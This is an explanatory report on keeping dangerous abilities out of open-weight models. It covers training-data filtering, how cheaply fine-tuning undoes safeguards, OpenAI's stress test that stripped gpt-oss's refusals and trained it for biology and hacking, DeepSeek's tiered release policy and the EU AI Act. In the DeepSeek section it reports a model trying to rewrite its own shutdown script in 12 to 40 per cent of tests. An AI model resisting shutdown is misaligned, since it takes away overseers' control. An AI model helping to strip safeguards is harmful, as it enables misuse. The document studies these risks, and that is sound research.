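In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep weapons knowledge out of a model from the start. They worked at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. EleutherAI publishes open models, so it has an interest in finding a safe way to release them. As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, the researchers used related but fairly harmless biology, such as how viruses can carry genes into cells.

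The filter had two stages. The first looked for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small AI model trained on labelled examples separated worrying documents from ordinary biology among the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

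The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model read unfiltered text. The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list had flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The "weak" filter differed only in the final phase, where the small AI model cleared nearly half of the flagged documents for training. For comparison, they applied two versions of circuit breaking to the unfiltered model.

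### What the filtered models lost and kept

It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know, because it can score well on a test without knowing the subject. The standard test has four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

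Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. This is encouraging, but none of these models was very capable. The researchers trained them only until they passed 50 per cent on the original biology test, barely more than they would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. A leading model contains far more knowledge, and it may be better at working out the removed material from what the filter left in.

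O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before any tampering. Further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but not the effect of the filtering. The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology that the filter removes, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted at the end, having withstood more than ten times as much training as defences added to already trained models.

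Filtering did not do best in every comparison. When the researchers altered a filtered model's internal activity as it answered, its multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far. But its scores on the harder version of the test did not, so it may have learned test-taking tricks rather than biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which often raised their scores on real biology.

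### Dozens of steps or 10,000

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning defences within dozens of steps. Even the most durable lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested them. The Deep Ignorance study, which Casper and O'Brien also led, reports 10,000 steps because its model never acquired the knowledge, whereas the other defences were added to models that already had it.

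The figures also come from different testers. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of a defence often report that it survives training on thousands of examples, but outsiders then break it much sooner. The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the filtered models, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

Two later studies by other teams at least support the ranking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine. In the first study, a filtered model needed about seven times as much text to relearn the subject as a model treated with unlearning, and in the second it needed up to 13 times as much.

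| Source | Defence | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Various, added after training | Dozens to several hundred steps | Defence undone |
| Shilov and colleagues | Unlearning | 50 steps, 13 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Shilov and colleagues | Strict filtering | 350 steps, 92 million tokens | Full recovery |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Still resistant when the test ended |

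The amount of training text is a better measure for comparing studies than the number of steps, because steps vary in size. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology in Shilov and colleagues' experiment but only about 30,000 in Deep Ignorance, so 350 steps in the first used about as much biology text as 3,000 in the second. Shilov and colleagues' full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and their strictly filtered model needed 92 million to catch up with a model trained on all of it, so an attacker would have been close to teaching the subject from the beginning.

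Even 10,000 training steps are cheap to run. The attack on Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each. That is less than Lermen and colleagues' budget for removing Llama 2's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited more by a shortage of good training material, because the texts and test questions used in their own work cost more than $200,000 to produce.

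That would stop many small actors from retraining the model themselves, though they could still download a version retrained by a better-funded group. Retraining would become easier if somebody released a suitable collection of texts, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they had filtered out.

### Giving the model the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied summaries.

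It is unclear how much this would help an attacker. Somebody who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. A model connected to a search engine could find the paper itself, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could too. The harder part is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, but they know of no direct test of whether large models also search better in fields they know. If they do, a filtered model would still be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one, even with web access.

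### Finer filters and removable parts

Deep Ignorance discarded whole documents, including many harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, its second-stage filter caught 98 per cent of the worrying documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were worrying. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, so a model could train on most of a history article and miss only a passage about surgery. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The effect of removing tokens grew steadily from their smallest model, with 61 million weights, to their largest, though even the largest is tiny by the standards of 2026.

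A model may still answer questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models responded to a question about dry lips by suggesting cancer or heart disease. Such a model still needs refusal training, which worked better here than the researchers expected. After the same refusal training, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

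Filtering fails if too much dangerous text slips through, so Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates mistakes. They reserved a small share of the model's parameters for biology. Texts labelled "biology" could change only those parameters during training, and at the end the researchers set them to zero. What the model learned from unlabelled biology texts also tended to be stored there, because those parameters were already the best at handling biology. The finished model was as hard to retrain as one with strict filtering, and training it took about 5 per cent more computing.

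Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. They gave each model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and could switch off any of them. One training run could therefore replace five filtered models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results were close to those of ordinary filtering. When half of the training text had no labels, the modules worked better than filtering. With a module switched off, the model performed on that subject like an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while a filtered model performed like one 85 per cent of the way through. But Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the modules have not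 yet been tested against a serious attack.

These methods all require a developer to train a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory started with three models that were already trained. Many recent models contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The researchers added new experts and continued training so that dangerous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light form of unlearning to the remaining model. The table gives scores on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score 25 per cent.

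| Model | Subject | Original | After removal | After removal and ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 83% | 32% | 43% |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 83% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 79% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 59% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 51% | 29% | 34% |

The best competing method left Qwen3.5 with a biology score of 44 per cent, which the same fine-tuning raised to 78. Jin and colleagues' method looks far more durable, but the last column covers only fine-tuning by the developer, on general text without life sciences, while the removable experts were still attached and could absorb anything dangerous. The developer deleted them afterwards. The table does not show how well the public version would resist somebody who downloads it and trains it on biology. Those experts are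 gone from that version, so the new knowledge would go into the rest of the model.

Removing biology also lowered Qwen3.5's general knowledge score from 82 to 77 per cent. Much of the loss was in biology and health, subjects that a hospital would want to keep. The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than three points because it compares the public version with the full version, which had already lost some ability.

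*Selective Capability Removal*, published a month later by the company Reflection, gives much less reason for hope about changing finished models, though it did not test Jin and colleagues' method. In one experiment, the researchers edited models to forget geography until they often failed to complete simple statements about capital cities. When the researchers asked for a yes or no to each candidate answer, the most heavily edited models still gave the right answer the highest "yes" score every time. In another experiment, they erased the programming language Perl cleanly in five out of five attempts, but all five models recovered at least half of the lost skill after training on eight examples.

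### Hacking and other hard cases

Biology suits filtering because the dangerous facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. Hacking is probably a much worse fit. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code closely for mistakes, as programmers do when they look for bugs. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks without much loss, but removing everything that teaches a model to spot mistakes in code would ruin it as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

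The cybersecurity results of 2026 can show that a model has forgotten facts about hacking, but not whether it can still build an exploit or fix a bug. Roland and colleagues built their cybersecurity module from research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and none of their tests of general ability required the model to write a program.

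Reflection's work on Perl gives a rough idea of the difficulty. In one set of five attempts, three damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. When the researchers added Bash to the skills that the method was supposed to protect, all five attempts damaged it. Perl and Bash are at least separate languages, whereas an attacker and a defender may need to understand exactly the same line of code. (Roland and colleagues had more success in isolating a rare language, but they did it during the original training.)

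Models also learn to hack by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering the text it was trained on would not have affected that. Z.ai could have left out the practice, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders too.

Filtering is a poor defence against misuse that needs no special knowledge, because any model that can write a business letter can write a fraudulent one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can produce abuse or comply with criminal requests without knowing any precise facts. Filtering can also fail on scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the results depend heavily on how a developer filters.

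### Models already published

None of these methods can change a file already downloaded. Copies of GLM-5.3 will still be able to write exploits next year, whatever Z.ai leaves out of its next model. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by withdrawing it and offering a safer replacement. Most ordinary users would probably switch if the replacement were better at their work, but an attacker who wants an ability the replacement lacks would keep the old model.

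Filtering has to happen before training, so a company that might publish its 2027 flagship model in 2028 would have to decide what to leave out while it was still planning to sell the model, perhaps to vaccine researchers who might need that material. Removable modules would ease this conflict. The company could sell the complete model to customers it had checked, then publish the weights without the dangerous modules, as Roland and colleagues propose.

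An older model whose weights are still private, such as Grok 3, is harder to protect. If xAI did not filter its training data, the company could try a method like Jin and colleagues' before publishing the weights, or pay to train the model again. Neither option exists for Grok 2.5, because its original weights are already public.

Even for future releases, filtering by one company does little if a rival publishes an equally capable model that has read everything.

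## OpenAI's and DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

Rivals' releases limit what one company can achieve by withholding a model's weights, and both OpenAI and DeepSeek take those releases into account. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model's dangerous abilities with those of existing open-weight models. DeepSeek made a similar comparison part of a written policy on 3 December 2026. This is a relative release condition, so a model that fails it can pass later without having changed, if other companies have released more dangerous models in the meantime. OpenAI also held gpt-oss to an absolute release condition, which is a fixed level of danger that a model must stay below regardless of what other companies have released.

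### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI could give gpt-oss away without undercutting its stronger closed models, but it still had to decide whether the weights were too dangerous to publish. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model and found it below High in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement.

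Those tests covered the model as OpenAI planned to publish it, but an attacker would change it first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise developers of earlier releases for measuring only how often the unmodified model refused. They worked at OpenAI, and before the company released gpt-oss, they modified it as they expected a serious attacker would. They removed its refusals almost completely, with little loss of general ability. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

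OpenAI's imagined attacker had technical expertise, relevant training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Small actors have far fewer resources. OpenAI also used its own training software, which few attackers could match. If gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold in this test, someone with a few hundred dollars was very unlikely to raise it to that level.

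### What the tests found

In biology, the models did well on written questions but badly at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory. The table compares them with human experts, using results from Wallace and colleagues' paper and OpenAI's model card.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss scored higher |
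| Problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | All scored higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) | All scored higher |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | All scored lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% (80th percentile) | All scored lower |

The retrained gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and trailed it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so it put gpt-oss below High too. The threshold was close, though, since in July 2025 OpenAI had treated another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

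The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found in its own tests that it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on average. Even the unmodified gpt-oss was clearly better than every other open-weight model on one of OpenAI's tests, but on most of the others, at least one rival scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological ability to what people could already download.

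That estimate may be too high, because they did not retrain the rival models in the same way. An attacker who spent a million dollars on R1 or Kimi K2 would presumably have improved those too.

The hacking results were less worrying. Extra training made hardly any measurable difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. They mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. An attacker can try again, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but they would not matter to someone searching public source code for flaws on a private machine.

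Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better than they did. They used fairly few training examples and simple software around the model, and an attacker could try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result, since it had already announced that it would release an open-weight model. But other developers were using refusal rates to justify publishing weights, so OpenAI had little reason to run the experiment if it only wanted to look careful.

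### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added a new test based on laboratory procedures that were not available online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and published its own account in October. OpenAI told METR that it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR counted eight. This disagreement, which is partly about what counts as adopting a recommendation, matters less than the limits on the review. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, which ruled out anything slow, such as a trial of whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help. METR assessed the method, but not whether releasing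 the weights was a good idea. It had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published.

METR's main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. This matters because, in the table of biology results, the models outscored experts on three of the five tests and fell short on two, so the verdict depends on how much each test counts. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology before testing, but it did not share them. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper from METR's discussion of this point, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

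OpenAI also left out attackers who benefit from someone else's larger budget. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which a small actor could then download for free. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this possibility.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and also sells access to the models on its own servers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the company will now assess unreleased models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

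DeepSeek approves models separately for hosting and for open release, so a model that is safe enough to host may not be safe enough to release. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. The company will therefore switch those safeguards off when it tests any model it plans to publish.

A provider's safeguards can make a large difference. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of one of its models from the consultancy Concordia AI, which published it in November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 12 per cent of the time with the provider's safeguards on and 40 per cent of the time with them off. The first figure would therefore badly understate the problem in the downloadable version, which users can run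 without those safeguards.

For each kind of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It then puts the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The new model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
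| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept. The safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that for L2 models DeepSeek must favour safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. Filtering training data is the most promising safeguard of that kind. DeepSeek does this, though the benefit depends on what it removes.

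DeepSeek ignores overall rankings when it assigns tiers. A model that is mediocre at most things but better at hacking than any closed model would be L3 for cyberattacks and would need a documented margin before release.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which led open-weight models at hacking but trailed the best closed ones, would probably have been rated L2 under DeepSeek's rules. Z.ai would then have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval to publish it, not just a two-week delay.

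Comparing DeepSeek's model with closed models is hard when companies restrict their best ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. DeepSeek would then have to rely on published scores or test against a weaker closed model. Using a weaker model would tend to put DeepSeek's own model in a higher tier, where the rules are stricter.

DeepSeek's test without safeguards has a bigger gap. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes it as running the model with the service-side safeguards off, to approximate what outsiders could do with the weights. If DeepSeek does nothing more, refusal training stays in place, and a model could pass by refusing harmful requests that it would otherwise be able to carry out. An attacker would remove that training too. OpenAI's experiment was closer to a real attack because it removed the refusals and then trained the model to do harm.

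### Who approves a release, and who can check

Models in L2 or L3 need approval from DeepSeek's new AI ethics committee, which has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who test models to be independent of those who release them. That should help protect the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee acting on them includes people who build and sell the models. OpenAI also made its decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss tests and agreed that the model was below High.

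If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists three possible responses: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, and removing the dangerous ability. Pausing is simple and reliable, but attempts to remove an ability from a finished model have often failed, so DeepSeek would need to check that users could not easily train the ability back in.

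With each model it publishes, DeepSeek will state which risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. The company has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, which ChinaTechNews notes relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. Outsiders will therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin for an L3 model, but may not learn how wide it was or how DeepSeek measured it.

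The tier itself is easier to check. If DeepSeek says that a model is weaker at hacking than the best open-weight model, anyone with enough processors can download both and give them the same test. Outsiders have never seen OpenAI's threshold, so they can't tell whether the company applied it. But they can test DeepSeek's claim only after it has published the weights. If the claim proved wrong, DeepSeek's reputation would suffer and it might make a better decision next time, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

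刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has commercial reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. It has built much of its reputation on open release, and withholding weights would disappoint developers who rely on them. But if a rule keeps its most capable models on its own servers, people who want to use them have to pay DeepSeek, so a strict L3 decision could be good for business as well as safety.

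### How a held-back model can become releasable

A model's tier depends on what other models exist. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 62 on an imaginary hacking test, but withholds the weights because it cannot document a safety margin.

| Month | What happens | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek finishes its model | 50 | 60 | L3 |
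| March | A closed developer launches a better model | 50 | 70 | L2 |
| May | A rival publishes weights | 58 | 70 | L2 |
| July | Another rival publishes weights | 65 | 76 | L1 |

DeepSeek's model scores 62 from January to July. In January the company needed a documented margin to publish it. In March it could have published without one if the committee had approved, and by July it needs neither the margin nor the committee's approval. DeepSeek has made no progress on safety in those six months. The requirements loosened because other companies changed the two scores that DeepSeek compares its model with. The open-weight score can hardly ever fall, because nobody can recall published weights.

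The policy therefore works as a timetable for releasing superseded models, with the dates determined by rivals' progress. If other companies' open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a DeepSeek model that only just matches that frontier when finished will move into L1 about four to seven months later.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and a retrained version of gpt-oss outperformed R1 in SecureBio's tests. While OpenAI was still testing, two stronger open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and decided that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. That conclusion would have been harder to reach a few weeks earlier, before the two models were released.

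### Little added risk, or many small steps

The argument for releasing DeepSeek's imaginary model in July is that its marginal risk is small, because attackers can already download a model that scores 65. Withholding it would keep the weights from hospitals and researchers who might prefer DeepSeek's model for other reasons, and who might instead use a rival's model with weaker safeguards.

This test works only if the same attackers can already use the stronger model. For example, a model with trillions of weights might score 65 but need a room full of processors, while DeepSeek's scores 62 on a single machine. Publishing the smaller model would then give small actors an ability that only richer groups had in practice, yet it would still fall in L1 under DeepSeek's comparison. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they left out of their own comparison. The test would be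 better if it compared each new model with the strongest existing one that an attacker could run on the same budget.

The more fundamental objection is that small increases add up. In the example, the best open-weight model went from 50 to 58 and then to 65. Each rival could have argued that its model was only slightly better than what people already had, yet the two releases together added 15 points, and nobody decided whether that was acceptable. A company that finishes a model scoring 68 in September can make the same argument by comparing it with the model scoring 65. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own paper and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

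Only L2 and L3 releases can raise the best open-weight score, because L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, each increase would require a red-line analysis and approval. But most developers are under no obligation to follow it, so the least cautious one ends up setting the score below which the others can release models without special approval. For example, if a company with no policy publishes a model that scores 80, DeepSeek can then treat any model that scores below 80 as L1.

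DeepSeek has partly anticipated the problem. According to 程, its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The committee therefore has the right information for an L2 or L3 model. L1 models do not go to the committee, so it is less clear what happens if the cumulative figure for one looks alarming. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, but somebody would have to invoke it.

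The steps have been large. In August 2025, none of the models that OpenAI tested could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Within a year, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed one, though on a different network. Since the release of GLM-5.3, a new model slightly worse than it at building exploits could qualify as L1 for cyberattacks, even though in April 2026 Anthropic considered similar abilities too dangerous for general release.

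### A fixed line

An absolute condition stops this drift. If a developer had decided in January never to publish a model scoring above 60, the model that scores 62 would stay private in July and afterwards, whatever rivals did.

Once a rival has published a model that scores 65, keeping the weaker one private gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. But a fixed line would protect people much better if all the capable developers observed it, because the rival would not have published its model either. A relative condition makes sense for a company that expects others to go ahead regardless, but if every company reasons this way, their releases can become more dangerous without limit. DeepSeek's rule is therefore easier to defend as a decision about one model than as a standard for the industry.

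Fixed thresholds are also hard to set. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model would help a novice, but most of its tests used harmless substitutes, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory work. A company can also quietly reinterpret a threshold when an important model is about to cross it. METR suggests that developers could publish specific thresholds, or show them to outside reviewers, before testing a model and update them regularly. Outsiders could then see whether a threshold had changed and ask why.

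OpenAI combined the two approaches for gpt-oss. It asked whether an attacker could raise the model's capability to High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A company that required satisfactory answers to both questions would avoid the drift, because a rival's release could change only the second answer. However, it might never be able to release some of its models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and thought that safe releases would then require new methods.

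DeepSeek's red lines are also meant to be fixed limits, but a red-line analysis is compulsory only in L2 and L3, so a model can become exempt by falling behind its competitors. Requiring the analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier, would close that gap with little extra work. For the hypothetical model in July, DeepSeek would still have to show that 62 was safe, and could not rely on someone else having published 65.

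### Choosing who gets the weights

OpenAI and DeepSeek were both deciding whether to give a model's weights to everyone or to no one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose some options in between. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that does not oppose open release as such, since it also wants the European Union to favour European open-weight developers when it buys technology.

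Özcan and colleagues would let most models remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds, so that a company would not judge its own model by its own secret criteria. They accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any of the open tiers.

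They illustrate the need for common thresholds with two models from 2025. Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people to make weapons, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's tests for weapons, which weakens the example, since a model can be better at mathematics and coding without being more useful for making weapons. DeepSeek's practice of judging each risk separately would at least have required comparing the models on weapons risk.

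Giving weights only to approved researchers has failed before, when Meta's first Llama model leaked within about a week. UK Biobank's health records could also leak, but that would expose the people in the database, while anyone who downloads a stolen model can use its abilities. The more dangerous the model, the fewer people a developer could safely trust with it, and a programme with only a handful of users would provide few of the benefits of openness.

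Sandboxes avoid that problem because the weights never leave the server. They would suit a researcher studying how a model works or how easily its safeguards fail, but not a hospital or business that needs its own copy. Somebody also has to pay for the servers and check the users, and Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should be prepared to do so. That is a lot to ask of a company that publishes weights partly because other people then pay to run them.

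## The European Union's rules for open models and those who modify them

OpenAI and DeepSeek set their own release conditions and can change them. Developers who offer models in the European Union also have legal duties under its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models, a category that includes most well-known language models, began on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

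Foreign companies have these duties too, even if they give their models away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that when a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the "provider" who owes the duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

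### What an open release escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main duties and the exemption for open-source models. The table also lists the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, which applies only to developers based outside the EU.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
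|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption mostly saves developers paperwork. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights, design and instructions for use already gives much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. Publishing these doesn't reveal what the model was trained on, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. None of the duties in the first five rows requires developers to train a model, open or closed, to refuse harmful requests.

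### Which licences qualify

Many models that people call open source would not qualify as open source under the EU's rules. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model without paying. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits the model to non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires an extra licence for companies with many users or for particular commercial uses. Developers may require credit, or require people who share modified versions to use the same licence. They may also verify users' identities for security and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

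The Apache licence for Grok-1 and gpt-oss meets these conditions. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires a separate agreement from some larger businesses. Grok 2.5's licence probably doesn't either, because its ban on training rival models has little to do with public safety.

A company can give away an old model and sell a new one without losing the exemption. The Commission accepts paid "premium versions" alongside an open model if nobody has to buy one to use the open model. The Commission would count the open model as a paid product if the company charged businesses for it while letting academics use it for free, or offered it only on a website with advertisements.

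### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model from these duties. That is sensible, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its risks.

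A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can easily remove the safeguards.

The threshold can miss capable models, perhaps including the larger gpt-oss model, with its 2.1 million hours of training on H100 processors. The European Commission suggests estimating the number of operations as

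processors × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

In one of its examples, the Commission lists an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of that. On those figures, training gpt-oss took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, little more than a third of the threshold. Even at peak speed, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24. OpenAI may have done other work that counts towards the threshold, such as generating private training text. If not, gpt-oss falls below it and qualifies for the exemption because of its licence. When OpenAI tested a retrained version, it was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. If the estimate is right, the Act did not require OpenAI to run those tests.

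### How the rules treat older models

Older models often fall below the threshold because developers used less computing to build them. The largest Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. This matters little because Llama 2 is weak by the standards of 2026. Newer models pose a greater difficulty. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. The Commission can change the threshold or designate the new model, but it would have to act before the developer published the weights to have much effect on misuse.

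The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. This resembles DeepSeek's tiers, but an old model does not automatically lose its classification when rivals overtake it. The provider normally argues against classification when it notifies the Commission, which is usually when the model is new. If the Commission designated the model itself, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The Commission also considers a model the same model from the start of its main training run, however much its developer later changes it.

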